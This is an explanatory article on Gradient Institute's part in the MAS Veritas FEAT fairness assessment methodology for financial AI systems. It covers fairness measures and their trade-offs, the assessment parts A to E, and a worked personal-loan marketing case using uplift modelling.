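# Gradient Institute and the Veritas method for assessing the fairness of AI in finance

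## Who built the method, and what Gradient Institute contributed

Gradient Institute is an independent, nonprofit research institute in Australia that aims to build ethics, accountability and transparency into AI systems. It develops algorithms, trains organisations that run AI systems and gives technical advice on AI policy. In 2020 it joined Veritas, a consortium of banks, insurers and technology firms convened by the Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), the country's central bank and financial regulator. A small core team within Veritas that included Gradient Institute spent that year writing a method for judging whether a financial institution's AI system treats people fairly. The consortium published it on 6 January 2021 as Veritas Document 1, the *FEAT Fairness Principles Assessment Methodology* (hereafter the 2021 methodology).

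### The FEAT Principles

The method was built to put into practice a set of principles that MAS had issued two years earlier. Mondo Visione's *Monetary Authority of Singapore Introduces New FEAT Principles* (2018), a copy of the regulator's press release of 12 November that year, presents them as guidance for firms that offer financial products and services. The fourteen principles fall under the four headings that give FEAT its name: fairness, ethics, accountability and transparency. They cover artificial intelligence and data analytics, which MAS shortens to AIDA. An AIDA system is any system that uses either one to make or support decisions. *Meet FEAT* (2018), a note by the law firm Cleary Gottlieb, describes the principles as probably the first guidelines of this kind from a central bank or financial regulator.

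Four of the fourteen concern fairness, and the 2021 methodology deals only with these. In plain words:

- F1: The system's decisions do not systematically disadvantage any individual or group, unless the institution can justify those decisions.
- F2: The institution can justify every personal attribute (a characteristic of a person, such as gender or nationality) that the system uses as an input.
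- F3: The institution regularly checks its data and models for accuracy and relevance, and to keep unintentional bias to a minimum.
- F4: The institution regularly reviews the system's decisions, so that its models behave as designed and intended.

The Principles, as reprinted in ITU's *Big data, machine learning, consumer protection and privacy*, list F1 and F2 under "Justifiability" and F3 and F4 under "Accuracy and Bias". F3 and F4 are closer to work that banks already do, since they routinely test their models for financial risk, but F1 and F2 are harder to act on. A credit-scoring system is meant to systematically refuse people who seem likely to default, so F1 can only ban disadvantage without justification, and MAS defined neither "disadvantage" nor "justification". A bank applying F1 still has to decide which groups to compare, how large a gap between them matters, and whether lower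 losses on bad loans justify the gap.

Lachlan McCalman, then Gradient Institute's Chief Practitioner, set out these gaps when he introduced the method to the public in *Assessing AI fairness in finance* (2021). He argued that the Principles look simple but contain questions that nobody can answer without an ethical judgement, such as when a group counts as "systematically disadvantaged" or which data count as "relevant". He also complained that the Principles give no guidance on which fairness measure, if any, a bank should use to detect a breach.

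### What a fairness measure is

A fairness measure is a number, computed from a system's data, predictions or decisions, that compares how the system treats different groups. McCalman gives the example of comparing error rates, or how often the system's predictions are wrong, for men and women. To see how this works and where it has problems, suppose 100 men and 100 women apply for a loan, and the bank approves everyone its model expects to repay.

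| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 100 | 100 |
| Applicants who would repay | 80 | 60 |
| Of these, refused by mistake | 8 | 6 |
| Applicants who would default | 20 | 40 |
| Of these, approved by mistake | 2 | 4 |
| Total approved | 74 | 58 |

The model is wrong about 10 men and 10 women, so the error rates are equal. They are also equal for each type of error, since in both groups the bank refuses one in ten of the people who would repay and approves one in ten of those who would default. But it lends to 74 men and only 58 women, so a measure that compares approval rates shows a gap of 16 percentage points. Among approved borrowers, about 3% of the men and about 7% of the women default, so a measure that looks only at this group gives a different result again.

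The bank could close the approval gap by approving 16 more women, but at least 10 of them would default, because only 6 of the 42 women it refused would have repaid. It could instead refuse 16 more men, but at least 14 of them would have repaid. Some of the conflict between fairness measures is mathematical. When two groups repay at different rates and a model approves some borrowers who default, equalising both types of error rate makes default rates among approved borrowers unequal. *Verifiable Fairness* (2023), a paper on computing fairness measures without exposing private data, reports that tens of measures have been proposed and cites such impossibility results.

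Choosing among the measures requires a view on what the bank owes its applicants. A person who favours equal error rates thinks that men and women who would repay should have the same chance of a loan, and accepts that one group may end up with fewer loans. A person who favours equal approval rates might reply that the women in the example repay less often because employers pay them less, and that a bank which takes repayment rates as given is passing that injustice on. More data would not settle their disagreement. McCalman made the same point about hiring. Some people think gender quotas are fair because they offset discrimination, others think blind hiring is fair because it hides the applicant's gender, and the two procedures select different people.

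Researchers outside the Veritas team had similar worries. Elias Bareinboim of Columbia University complained that the choice of metric is almost always arbitrary. He made the point in a tutorial abstract in *Track 1*, the 2021 tutorial listing of FAccT, a research conference on fairness, accountability and transparency in computing. Falaah Arif Khan, Eleni Manis and Julia Stoyanovich, who taught another tutorial there, argued that most formal definitions of fairness are inspired by political philosophy but not properly grounded in it. They compared definitions such as equal approval rates with philosophical ideas such as John Rawls's fair equality of opportunity to see how well each pair matched.

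So MAS could not have completed F1 by adding a formula that would suit every system in a bank. McCalman concluded that the people responsible for a system have to choose its measures themselves, since no jurisdiction had yet made particular measures compulsory. That leaves an institution some room to pick a measure that makes it look good, and much of the 2021 methodology is about making the institution justify its choice.

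### From announcement to publication

MAS announced Veritas on 13 November 2019, and Deputy Prime Minister Heng Swee Keat presented it that day as part of Singapore's National AI Strategy. *MAS partners financial industry to create framework for responsible use of AI* (Chan, 2019) lists 17 members: MAS, the state-backed investor SGInnovate, the accounting and consulting firm EY, and 14 financial institutions. Gradient Institute was not yet among them. The plan then covered three uses of AI (customer marketing, risk scoring and fraud detection), with a report due in the second half of 2020.

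By 28 May 2020 MAS had narrowed the first phase to two uses and given each to a team. Finextra's *Monetary Authority of Singapore begins collation of 'fairness' metrics*, a reprint of the announcement, has the assignments:

- Customer marketing went to the bank HSBC, IAG Firemark Labs and Gradient Institute.
- Credit risk scoring went to United Overseas Bank (UOB), which is based in Singapore, and Element AI.

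FinTech Futures' *Singapore develops “fairness metrics” for AI adoption in finance* describes Element AI as a Canadian AI start-up and Firemark Labs as Insurance Australia Group's start-up incubator. McCalman also names EY as part of the core team, though MAS had not given EY a use case in May.

Eight members had joined since November, bringing the total to 25. The membership list in The Business Times' *MAS to create 'fairness metrics' for AI, analytics adoption in financial services* adds up to 25 only if "IAG Firemark Labs and Gradient Institute" counts as one entry, so the institute appears to have shared a membership with the Australian insurer. The other new members included Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and two more financial institutions.

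In May 2020, MAS asked the two teams to develop "fairness metrics", which the consortium would document in a white paper and release as open-source code by the end of the year. Sopnendu Mohanty, MAS's chief fintech officer, spoke of a mathematical way to validate systems against the FEAT Principles. On 6 January 2021, a few days late, the consortium delivered work that was broader than MAS had requested. Mondo Visione's *Veritas Initiative Addresses Implementation Challenges In The Responsible Use Of Artificial Intelligence* (2021), again a reprint of MAS's release, announces two white papers and the code for both uses. The first white paper is the 2021 methodology and the second contains the case studies.

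The method includes mathematics, but its core is a five-part procedure. The system owner (the people who design, build and run the system) answers 18 questions, and an independent assessor then judges how far the system is aligned with F1 to F4. The metrics that MAS had commissioned became one component of this procedure, which is understandable given McCalman's view that no single measure could serve a whole industry. The procedure is voluntary. Jamieson and Lai (2021), in *Fairness principles for artificial intelligence and data analytics*, a law firm's commentary, note that it places no regulatory obligations on financial institutions.

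### The people and their publications

The project's public record names two people from Gradient Institute, McCalman and Principal Researcher Daniel Steinberg. On 4 March 2021 they taught a tutorial on the method at FAccT with Grace Abuhamad of Element AI and Marc-Etienne Brunet, of both Element AI and the Vector Institute, an AI research centre in Toronto. Gradient Institute's *Using harms and benefits to ground practical AI fairness assessments in finance* (2021) includes a recording of the tutorial. The presenters called the method one of the first practical fairness assessments that a major regulator had implemented, adding "as guidance" in brackets. They also said the team had applied it to live systems at two large banks, which they did not name, though HSBC and UOB were the two banks in the core team.

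Those live assessments remained internal to the banks. McCalman explained that an assessment discloses a system's objectives, performance and customer profile, which are all sensitive, so the team built its published case studies on synthetic and open data. Outsiders can therefore check the method only on synthetic or public cases.

*Assessing AI Fairness in Finance* (McCalman, Steinberg and colleagues, 2022), the academic account, appeared in January 2022 in *Computer*, a magazine of the engineering society IEEE. It is easy to confuse with McCalman's piece from the year before, which has almost the same title. The four-page paper has six authors: McCalman, Steinberg, Abuhamad, Brunet, Robert C. Williamson and Richard Zemel. Williamson was at the University of Tübingen in Germany. Abuhamad had become research lead of the AI Trust and Governance Lab at ServiceNow, the American software company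 that bought Element AI. Zemel was a co-founder of the Vector Institute.

Gradient Institute's *Designing a practical approach to AI fairness* summarises the article's argument that a bank must commit to fairness objectives for each system and show evidence that the system meets them. The bank should derive those objectives from the harms and benefits the system creates, and put more effort into assessing systems that pose more risk.

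### Which parts belong to Gradient Institute

Very little of this work is Gradient Institute's alone. *Monetary Authority of Singapore*, the institute's own description of the project, calls it "collaboratively developed" and names the other core members. The other organisations in the consortium reviewed the result. The accounts by MAS, McCalman and the tutorial's presenters do not attribute particular questions or parts of the 2021 methodology to any one organisation, so only the core team as a whole can safely be credited with the general method.

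Gradient Institute's contribution is easiest to see in the customer-marketing work. The team's case study concerned a system that markets personal loans, and McCalman uses "we" when describing the reasoning behind it. But HSBC and Firemark Labs shared the assignment, and Jamieson and Lai refer to the published example simply as HSBC's. All three organisations should get credit for it. UOB and Element AI developed the measures for credit scoring.

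Gradient Institute also shares credit for the ideas in the *Computer* article, since four of the article's six authors came from outside the institute. One of those ideas, starting from harms to groups of people, was in circulation before Veritas began. Weerts, Dudík and colleagues (2023), who describe the open-source fairness toolkit Fairlearn, take the same approach and credit it to work that Kate Crawford presented in 2017. The Veritas team added a way for a bank to use it in a formal assessment.

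Some later accounts misplace the credit. ServiceNow's *Can AI make banking fairer?* traces the method to 2018 and to Singapore's finance ministry. But 2018 was the year MAS and its industry advisers produced the FEAT Principles, well before Gradient Institute or Element AI joined. The institute deserves part of the credit for the 2021 methodology, a larger part for the marketing case, and credit as lead author of the article in *Computer*. McCalman's public explanation from February 2021 is the only substantial piece that Gradient Institute produced alone.

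## How to carry out a fairness assessment

An assessment involves the developer, who builds the AIDA system; the deployer, who runs it; and the assessor, who judges it. The developer and deployer are together called the system owner and answer the 18 questions. When a bank builds its own models, the developer and deployer may be on the same team. When it buys a model from a vendor, the vendor knows what data went into the model and the bank knows the customers, so they have to answer the questions together.

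Li, in *Responsible AI, FEAT & Veritas*, a 2021 slide deck from MAS's AI Development Office, breaks the work into six steps.

| Step | Output |
|---|---|
| 1. Define the scope | Part A questions, on the system's objectives and context |
| 2. Adapt the assessment | Part B to E questions, on data, disadvantage, personal attributes and monitoring |
| 3. Gather information | Everything the owner needs to complete the assessment |
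| 4. Decide on measures | The chosen measures, with a justification for each choice |
| 5. Complete the analysis and review | A self-assessment report, with feedback from people inside the institution |
| 6. Address feedback and report | External reporting |

Most of this process can fairly be called self-assessment, since the owner collects the evidence, picks the measures and writes the analysis before the assessor judges the result. The assessor must be independent of the owner but may well work for the same bank, because the Veritas team designed the assessment to fit into banks' existing model reviews.

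Gradient Institute's *Fairness assessment framework for AI systems in finance*, a republished version of McCalman's 2021 article, describes two competing requirements for the method. It had to suit a whole industry and systems with very different purposes, yet be specific enough for staff who are not experts in ethics or algorithmic fairness. The team responded with three design choices, which the *Computer* article later restated: owners set their own fairness objectives and prove that the system meets them, they derive their measures from harms and benefits, and they assess riskier systems in more detail.

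### Deciding how much to assess

Scaling the assessment to risk comes first in practice, because a large bank may have hundreds of models, many of them small experiments, and could not fully assess them all. Gradient Institute suggests that banks sort their systems into risk levels, using factors such as these:

- Internal complexity, which makes a system's behaviour harder to reason about.
- Autonomy. A model that refuses loans by itself is riskier than one that advises a loan officer.
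- The size of the impact when the system makes a mistake.
- The number of people it affects.

The highest-risk systems would get the full assessment. Medium-risk systems would get a less detailed one or only some of the questions, and a model that only informs future research might be exempt. Banks typically grade their models in a similar way already, but by the risk of financial losses, so they would need to consider harm to customers as well. The team left the details to each bank because banks organise their reviews differently.

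One weakness is that a bank has to estimate a system's impact before doing the assessment that would reveal it. A model that picks which customers to call about a loan can look harmless until someone asks what happens to the people who say yes. The number of people affected can also mislead, since a system may seriously harm a small group and still be rated low risk. Li's order of work helps with both problems if banks follow it, because the system's owner takes up Part A while defining the scope and adapts the other parts afterwards. It would be sensible to complete Part A for every system that affects customers before setting the risk level.

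### Part A: objectives and context

In Part A, the owner explains what the system is for, whom it affects, how it may harm or benefit them, and what fairness objectives it should meet. These answers matter most for F1, because they define what "disadvantage" means for this system. They are also the standard for the rest of the assessment.

The team wanted owners to start from people and harms, and to choose measures afterwards. In the earlier example of a bank that lends to men and women, the owner might identify two harms and one benefit, each of which leads to a measure:

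- A person who would have repaid is refused. The matching measure is the share of creditworthy applicants the bank refuses in each group, which is 10% for both.
- A person gets a loan and cannot repay it. The measure is the default rate among approved borrowers, which is about 3% for men and 7% for women.
- A person gets a loan that they wanted. The measure is the approval rate, which is 74% for men and 58% for women.

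These three measures are standard, but a system with unusual effects may need a new one. Useful evidence for Part A includes the terms of the product, complaints, and records of who applied and what happened to them.

A poor answer is usually too vague to test, such as a promise to treat all customers fairly. If the owner instead promises to keep the refusal rate for creditworthy women within two percentage points of the rate for men, the assessor can check whether the system meets that limit and press the owner on why they chose it.

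The other common failing is to leave out a group. In a study summarised by the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, AI teams that had no process for reaching customers or outside experts relied on their own experiences and identities to decide which groups to examine. The members of many AI teams have similar backgrounds, so they can easily overlook people unlike themselves. An assessor should ask how the owner drew up the list of groups and who else saw it.

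### Part B: bias in data and models

Part B covers errors and biases in the data and the model, and what the owner has done about them. It corresponds most closely to F3, which requires institutions to minimize unintentional bias.

*A Legal Framework for Artificial Intelligence Fairness Reporting* (Yap and Lim, 2022) describes several ways bias can enter a model. If a lender used to turn away members of a minority without assessing them, its records will contain too few of them. A model trained to copy unfair decisions by staff will reproduce the unfairness. A model can also perform worse for a group simply because it had few examples to learn from. Jamieson and Lai note that, in the Veritas team's marketing case, banks had historically approved a smaller share of loan applications from foreign nationals, so a system trained on those records could disadvantage this group further.

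Lending data is also incomplete. The earlier example included which applicants would have repaid, but a real bank learns this only about the people it approves. With the figures in that example, it would see 4 defaults among its 58 female borrowers but would not know how many of the 42 women it refused would have repaid. So it could not calculate the refusal rate for creditworthy women from its own records. It would have to estimate the rate, perhaps from refused applicants who borrowed elsewhere, or by approving a small random sample of people it would normally refuse and seeing whether they repay.

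Good evidence for Part B therefore includes the number of people from each group in the data, an account of how the bank produced its labels (the outcomes that the model learns to predict), and the model's accuracy for each group. A single accuracy figure for all customers is poor evidence, because good results for a large group can hide bad results for a small one. A claim that the data contain no bias because they are complete is also poor evidence, because complete data can still record unfair decisions.

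### Part C: measuring disadvantage

The owner now computes the measures and compares the results with the objectives from Part A. This is the most direct test of F1. The owner also reports how well the system serves its business purpose and any trade-offs between that purpose and fairness.

A gap is hard to interpret without a threshold. Yap and Lim describe the four-fifths rule, recommended by the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, under which one group's chance of being hired should be at least four-fifths of the other's. If the example bank applied this rule to loans, it would divide 58% by 74% and get 0.78, just below the required 0.8. The rule comes from hiring and has no special authority in lending, so an owner who used it would still have to justify it.

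The assessor should also check how much of the gap could be due to chance. With 100 people in each group, the 95% confidence interval for the 16-point gap in approvals runs from about 3 to 29 points, so the gap is probably real but could be small or very large. The gap in default rates is based on only six defaults, too few to show that men and women differ. This uncertainty is greatest for small minorities, who are often the people most in need of protection.

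The report should also cover alternatives, such as closing the approval gap by lending to more women. If the owner rejects that option, the report should include the number of extra defaults it would cause and the reason for rejecting it. It is a warning sign if Part C contains only a single favourable number, such as the example bank's equal error rates, without its uncertainty or any alternatives.

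### Part D: personal attributes

In Part D, the owner lists and justifies each personal attribute that the system uses. F2 requires this, and Jamieson and Lai also link Part D to F1, because an attribute can either cause a disadvantage or help to correct one.

Removing every sensitive attribute does not ensure fairness. Yap and Lim call this approach "fairness through unawareness" and explain that the model can infer the missing attributes from other data that correlate with them. They give the example of a bank that scores credit card applicants on their spending on certain products. The bank might put some groups at a disadvantage, and possibly break the UK's Equality Act, without using any protected characteristic. In the Veritas marketing case, Jamieson and Lai report that leaving out nationality would have given foreign nationals a higher rejection rate, and that the team treated this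 as a justification for keeping the attribute.

To show whether using an attribute such as gender is justified, the system's owner runs the system with and without it and reports the change in both business performance and fairness measures. If removing gender barely changes profit but halves the gap between men and women, keeping it will be hard to justify. Saying only that the attribute improves accuracy is a poor answer. So is saying that the system does not use gender, if the owner has not checked whether other inputs stand in for it.

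The owner should also distinguish between using an attribute to make decisions and using it to test them. A bank cannot compare men and women unless it knows each person's sex. The law may restrict such tests. The EU's GDPR generally forbids firms to process data such as ethnicity and religion unless an exception applies. Yap and Lim point out that this can also stop an engineer from using the data to correct bias. A bank that operates in several countries may be able to run a test in one but not in another.

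### Part E: monitoring and review

The first four parts describe a system at one moment, but customers, products and the economy change. In Part E, the owner shows how the institution will notice if the system stops meeting its objectives, which serves F3 and F4.

For the marketing case, Jamieson and Lai describe a plan in which the bank would run an analysis before each campaign to catch any large shift in the system's parameters, monitor the system's output during the campaign, and have senior managers review the results afterwards. They also report a proposal to build such oversight on existing rules. In Singapore, this could mean adding the daily operation of AIDA systems to the duties that senior managers already have under MAS's guidelines on individual accountability.

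An assessor should find out the names of the people responsible for monitoring, how often they check, what result would make them act, and whether they have the authority to stop the system. Their checks should include the fairness measures from Part C. Many banks already monitor models closely for accuracy and profit and could easily submit that process as the answer to Part E, but it could run for years without anyone noticing that the gap between two groups had doubled.

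### Can an owner set an easy test?

The obvious objection to this method is that the system's owner chooses the criteria for passing. If the example bank commits to equal error rates, it can pass by showing that they are equal, without ever reporting the 16-point gap in approval rates. If it instead commits to keeping that gap below 20 points, it would still pass, even though it would fail the four-fifths rule.

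The team let system owners choose how to measure fairness because it thought no single measure could suit every system. Gradient Institute answers the objection to this freedom by separating the question of what is fair in a given situation from the question of whether the system does what its owner claimed. An expert can answer the second question from the completed assessment. The first stays open, and the bank can share parts of the assessment with affected customers, independent ethics panels, regulators or the public so that they can challenge the owner's answer. Grace Abuhamad, one of the method's developers, gave similar advice in ServiceNow's article: "be fully transparent about what your vision of fairness is".

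Separating the questions has some value even if nobody outside the bank sees the assessment. The owner has to write down a claim and the reasons for it, so colleagues can see if the claim is weak. A system is much harder to criticise if its designers never said what they were aiming for.

The assessor also has to question the owner's objective. The job is to judge how far the system is aligned with F1 to F4, and F1 depends on whether a disadvantage is justified. Checking the system only against the owner's objective does not settle that. A good assessor would compute a few measures that the owner left out and ask for an explanation of any large gap.

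The reply is weaker on outside challenge, which depends on voluntary disclosure. Gradient Institute only hopes that institutions will publish some or all of their assessments. They have strong reasons not to, including the confidentiality that kept the team's own live assessments private. A bank with an easy objective also has more to lose from publishing than a bank with a demanding one, so the assessments that most need outside criticism are the least likely to receive it.

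Yap and Lim propose a stronger rule, under which companies would disclose their use of machine learning models, the fairness measures they chose and the resulting trade-offs, and their methods for reducing bias. Companies would also release their datasets for public inspection or an outside audit. The rule would be "comply or explain", so a company could decline but would have to give its reasons, which shareholders and others could judge. A duty to assess would not by itself lead to this disclosure. Yap and Lim note that the GDPR already requires an impact assessment for high-risk uses of personal data, but does not require firms to publish it or to report any fairness measures.

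It seems unrealistic to expect a bank to publish its full datasets, because they contain so much about its customers. The objectives, the list of groups and the reasons for choosing each measure are less sensitive, and an outsider needs them to dispute the owner's idea of fairness. Unless banks are required to release at least these, the team's reply holds only for banks that choose to publish and for regulators that ask to see the assessment.

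Banks could also seek other views earlier. The Digital Transformation Agency's *5. Fairness*, guidance for the Australian government's own use of AI, likewise lets the people responsible for each system define fairness. But it recommends that they consult experts and affected parties about the trade-offs while they are defining it. A bank could do the same during Part A without publishing anything.

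### What counting harms leaves out

The team conceded two difficulties that affect even an honest owner with a demanding objective.

Most standard fairness measures count how often a harm occurs, which treats every instance as equally bad. Gradient Institute gives the example of a cancelled credit card, which is a nuisance for a wealthy person but can be devastating for someone temporarily short of money. The example bank wrongly refuses 10% of creditworthy men and 10% of creditworthy women. Suppose the men mostly find another lender and lose $200 each, while the women have fewer options and lose $1,000 each. The average loss per creditworthy applicant is then $20 for men and $100 for women, but a measure that only counts wrongful refusals would show no difference.

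An owner can partly correct for this by weighting each case by severity, or by reporting results separately for customers on low incomes. But someone has to estimate the severity, and financial harm is the easiest kind to estimate. Gradient Institute says it is impossible to capture something like wellbeing or mental anguish in mathematics.

The second difficulty is that most systems cause more than one kind of harm, and there is no agreed way to weigh them against each other. The example bank wrongly refuses 8 men and 6 women, and it lends to 2 men and 4 women who then default. Let one bad loan count as *w* times as harmful to the customer as one mistaken refusal. The total harm per 100 applicants is then:

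- Men: 8 + 2*w*
- Women: 6 + 4*w*

If *w* is 1, a default counts as being as bad as a refusal, both totals are 10, and the system looks even-handed. If a default is three times as bad, the same data give totals of 14 for men and 18 for women, so women are worse off. If a default is only half as bad, the totals are 9 and 8, and men are worse off. Gradient Institute calls such trade-offs an unsolved problem, and the 2021 methodology offers guidance and examples but no value for *w*.

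A bank that leaves *w* out and reports only its overall error rate is still choosing a weight, because that rate counts both kinds of mistake equally, which is the same as setting *w* to 1. It would be more honest to report each harm separately and show how the conclusion changes over a range of plausible weights. If women fare worse at every weight in the range, the assessor can be fairly confident that the disadvantage is real. If the conclusion changes within the range, as it does here, the owner has to state and defend the weight the bank is using.

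## A worked case: assessing a system that markets personal loans

The customer-marketing case by HSBC, IAG Firemark Labs and Gradient Institute in Veritas Document 2, the *FEAT Fairness Principles Assessment Case Studies*, concerns a simulated system that markets unsecured personal loans, which are loans without collateral. The example bank's credit model decides who gets a loan, so its mistakes clearly belong to the system under assessment, but a marketing system only picks which customers to call. The three organisations therefore had to deal with an argument that the marketing system's owner could make, that a later default has nothing to do with marketing because the customer chose to apply and the credit department approved the loan.

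### Responsibility for what happens after the call

The team rejected the argument and started from the principle that if marketing causes someone to take a product they would otherwise have gone without, the marketing system shares responsibility for the product's good and bad effects. For example, McCalman says that someone assessing a system that encourages people to take up smoking should consider the harm smoking does.

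Under the principle, the owner lists default as a possible harm of a loan in Part A of the assessment, which covers harms and benefits. Without it, the owner could list only the direct effects of marketing, such as the annoyance of an unwanted call. The principle also covers benefits. A customer the bank never calls may miss a helpful loan, so a bank can treat a group unfairly by leaving it out as well as by targeting it.

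Under the principle, marketing is not responsible for every loan that follows a call, because some customers would have borrowed anyway. The case is harder when a customer who says yes might otherwise have borrowed from a competitor, perhaps at a higher rate. The bank's records would show a loan caused by its call, but the customer would have been in debt either way.

"Shares responsibility" is also vague, since the customer and the credit department have a share too. This vagueness matters less when comparing groups, because if marketing has the same share of responsibility for every group, the size of that share does not change which group is worse off. The vagueness would matter if, for example, one group understood the loan's terms less well and the sales call took advantage of that.

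### Estimating what the call changed

To apply the principle, the owner needs to know which loans and defaults the marketing caused. The usual tool is uplift, the change in the probability of an outcome that is caused by an action:

uplift = P(outcome | contacted) − P(outcome | not contacted)

If 8% of contacted customers take a loan and 3% of similar customers do so without contact, the uplift in loans is 5 percentage points.

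Kadıoğlu and Michalský (2024), in *Fairness Evaluation for Uplift Modeling in the Absence of Ground Truth*, describe four types of customer:

- Persuadables buy only if the firm contacts them.
- Sure things buy either way.
- Lost causes buy in neither case.
- Do-not-disturbs buy unless the firm contacts them.

A bank wants to call the persuadables, but it cannot observe who they are. If a customer takes a loan after a call, she could be a persuadable or a sure thing. To find out, the bank would have to both call her and not call her, and compare the results.

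The bank can do this for groups by calling a random half of its customers, leaving the other half alone, and comparing how many in each half take a loan. The choice has to be random because staff would otherwise tend to call the customers who seemed keenest. Those customers would have borrowed more often even without a call, so the comparison would overstate the effect of calling. A bank that has only records of past campaigns can try to adjust for such differences, but *Uplift Modeling and Heterogeneous Treatment Effects*, a textbook chapter, warns that the estimates become fragile.

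To choose individual customers, the bank can train one model on the contacted group and another on the uncontacted group. For each customer, it subtracts the second model's prediction from the first's to get the predicted uplift. It then calls the customers with the highest predicted uplift until it runs out of budget.

### Why counting loans is not enough

The figures below are invented and do not come from Document 2. They show what happens per 1,000 customers in a majority group and in a group at greater risk of default.

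| Per 1,000 customers | Majority group | At-risk group |
|---|---|---|
| Loans without contact | 30 | 30 |
| Loans with contact | 80 | 60 |
| Added loans | 50 | 30 |
| Defaults without contact | 1 | 3 |
| Defaults with contact | 4 | 9 |
| Added defaults | 3 | 6 |
| Added defaults per added loan | 6% | 20% |

An owner who compared only loans would see 50 added loans in the majority group and 30 in the at-risk group. If a loan counts as a benefit, the at-risk group seems to be missing out, and the obvious remedy is to call more of its members. The bank would need to call about 1,667 of them to add 50 loans, and those calls would also add 10 defaults. The owner would therefore miss the harm from defaults and be encouraged to increase it.

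The bank's own interest in avoiding defaults may not prevent this. *Uplift Modeling and Heterogeneous Treatment Effects* describes a simple profit rule, under which a firm contacts a customer if the expected added profit is greater than the cost of contact. Suppose the bank earns $1,000 on each loan that a customer repays, loses $3,000 on each default, and spends $5 on each call. Calling 1,000 at-risk customers adds 24 good loans and 6 bad ones. These loans earn the bank $6,000 after defaults and the calls cost $5,000, so the bank makes $1,000 even though one in five of the added loans goes bad.

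McCalman says the team's measures included how much marketing increased the default rate compared with "walk in" customers, who come to the bank on their own. The team calculated this increase for all customers and for particular at-risk groups. In the invented example, the default rate among borrowers rises from 3.3% to 5% in the majority group and from 10% to 15% in the at-risk group. An owner could truthfully report that marketing raised the default rate by half in both groups. But the increase is 1.7 percentage points in the majority group and 5 in the at-risk group, so an assessor should ask for the difference as well as the ratio.

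The 6% and 20% are the default rates of the persuaded customers only if the call changes nothing for anyone else. For example, a call might convince a customer who would have borrowed anyway to borrow more than planned and later default, which would add a default without adding a loan.

Defaults are also rare, so the bank needs large groups to measure them. With 1,000 contacted and 1,000 uncontacted customers in the at-risk group, the 95% confidence interval for added defaults runs from about 1 fewer to 13 more per 1,000. With 10,000 of each, it runs from about 4 to 8 more. But the larger test would cause about 60 defaults among vulnerable customers, so an owner should decide in advance what result would end it early.

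### Finding the customers the bank missed

An assessor may also want to know whether the bank overlooked people who would have gained from a call, and whether it did so more often in one group. Most standard measures cannot be used to determine this directly. Of the six common measures that Kadıoğlu and Michalský review, only two work without knowing whom the bank should have contacted, and both only compare how often the system selects each group.

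They propose a way to estimate the missing information after a campaign:

1. For each contacted customer, take the actual result (1 for a purchase, 0 for none) and subtract the predicted probability of a purchase without contact.
2. For each uncontacted customer, take the predicted probability of a purchase with contact and subtract the actual result.
3. Rank everyone by this score, and treat the top of the list as the people the firm should have contacted.

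Suppose the bank called a customer who then took a loan, and the model predicted a 3% chance that she would have borrowed without the call. Her score is 0.97. Now suppose the bank did not call another customer, and he did not borrow. If the model predicted an 8% chance that he would have borrowed if called, his score is 0.08.

The owner can then compare the estimated number of missed customers in each group. But the woman who scored 0.97 may be a sure thing whom the model misjudged. Part of every score comes from the same models that the owner is testing, so if they work poorly for a minority, the check will also work poorly for that minority. Kadıoğlu and Michalský accept that the quality of the labels depends on the models. They tested the method on Starbucks promotional offers, where a purchase is a reasonable sign of success. For loans, the method would count a customer who borrowed and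 then defaulted as a correct choice, unless the bank measured a different outcome, such as repayment.

Other researchers have tried to build fairness into the uplift model during training. In *Responsible Uplift Modeling*, Idan and Li (2025) present what they describe as the first such method and report promising results on real-world datasets. A bank using such a method would still have to choose which outcomes to make fair.

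### The finding on foreign nationals

Foreign nationals had lower approval rates in the past, and ignoring nationality would have raised their rejection rate. The information here about nationality comes from a law firm summary by Jamieson and Lai, which gives no figures from Document 2.

People often hide an attribute to prevent discrimination, but hiding nationality can cause harm here, probably because the marketing system does not decide who gets a loan. Suppose the credit department approves 80% of citizens at a certain income and 60% of foreign nationals at the same income. A marketing model that cannot use nationality will give both groups the same estimate, between 60% and 80%. That estimate will be too high for foreign nationals, so the bank will invite some of them to apply and then refuse them. Under the principle of responsibility, marketing shares the blame for those refusals,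 because the customers would not have applied without the call.

Jamieson and Lai describe "lifting the threshold for foreign nationals" as a way to mitigate the bias. This most naturally means that foreign nationals would need a higher score before the bank called them, which would fit the aim of avoiding refusals. It could also mean relaxing the requirement so that more of them get a call. The two changes have opposite effects on who receives an offer, so anyone copying this step needs to know which is meant.

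In another invented example, a bank using a low threshold calls 500 foreign nationals, of whom 50 apply, 30 get a loan and 20 are unsuccessful. With a higher threshold it calls 200, of whom 25 apply, 20 get a loan and 5 are unsuccessful. The rejection rate falls from 40% to 20%, but 10 fewer people get a loan. If the system's owner reported only the rejection rate, the higher threshold would seem to have no downside.

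The team justified using nationality on the grounds that the system needed it to meet the objectives from Part A. Jamieson and Lai say this justification satisfied both F1 and F2. The reasoning is sound if the objective is to avoid encouraging applications that will fail. If the objective were to give citizens and foreign nationals equal access to loan offers, the same evidence might count against using nationality.

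The marketing team also had to take the credit department's decisions as given. If that department refuses foreign nationals without good reason, a marketing model that learns to avoid them will make the problem harder to see, because fewer will apply and the bank will record fewer refusals. An assessor who sees a gap in approval rates should ask for the credit system's own fairness assessment before accepting the marketing system's use of nationality.

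### Monitoring a campaign

The plan described under Part E included checks before, during and after a campaign. Like the system, the plan was hypothetical; Jamieson and Lai write that HSBC "hypothesised" it.

In the invented loan example, analysis before the campaign might show that a retrained model had raised the at-risk group's share of calls from 10% to 25%. The owner could then find out why before the calls began. During the campaign, staff could track each group's calls, applications and refusals, since those figures would be available within days or weeks.

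Defaults take much longer to appear than sales. A review held when the calls end would cover the loans the campaign sold but few of the defaults it caused, so senior managers would need to meet again months later. They would also need results from a randomly chosen group that the bank did not call. Walk-in customers are a weaker comparison, because the people the system picks to call may differ from those who walk in. The bank loses some sales in every campaign by not calling the random group, which gives the marketing department a reason to drop the comparison.

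### How the credit-scoring case differs

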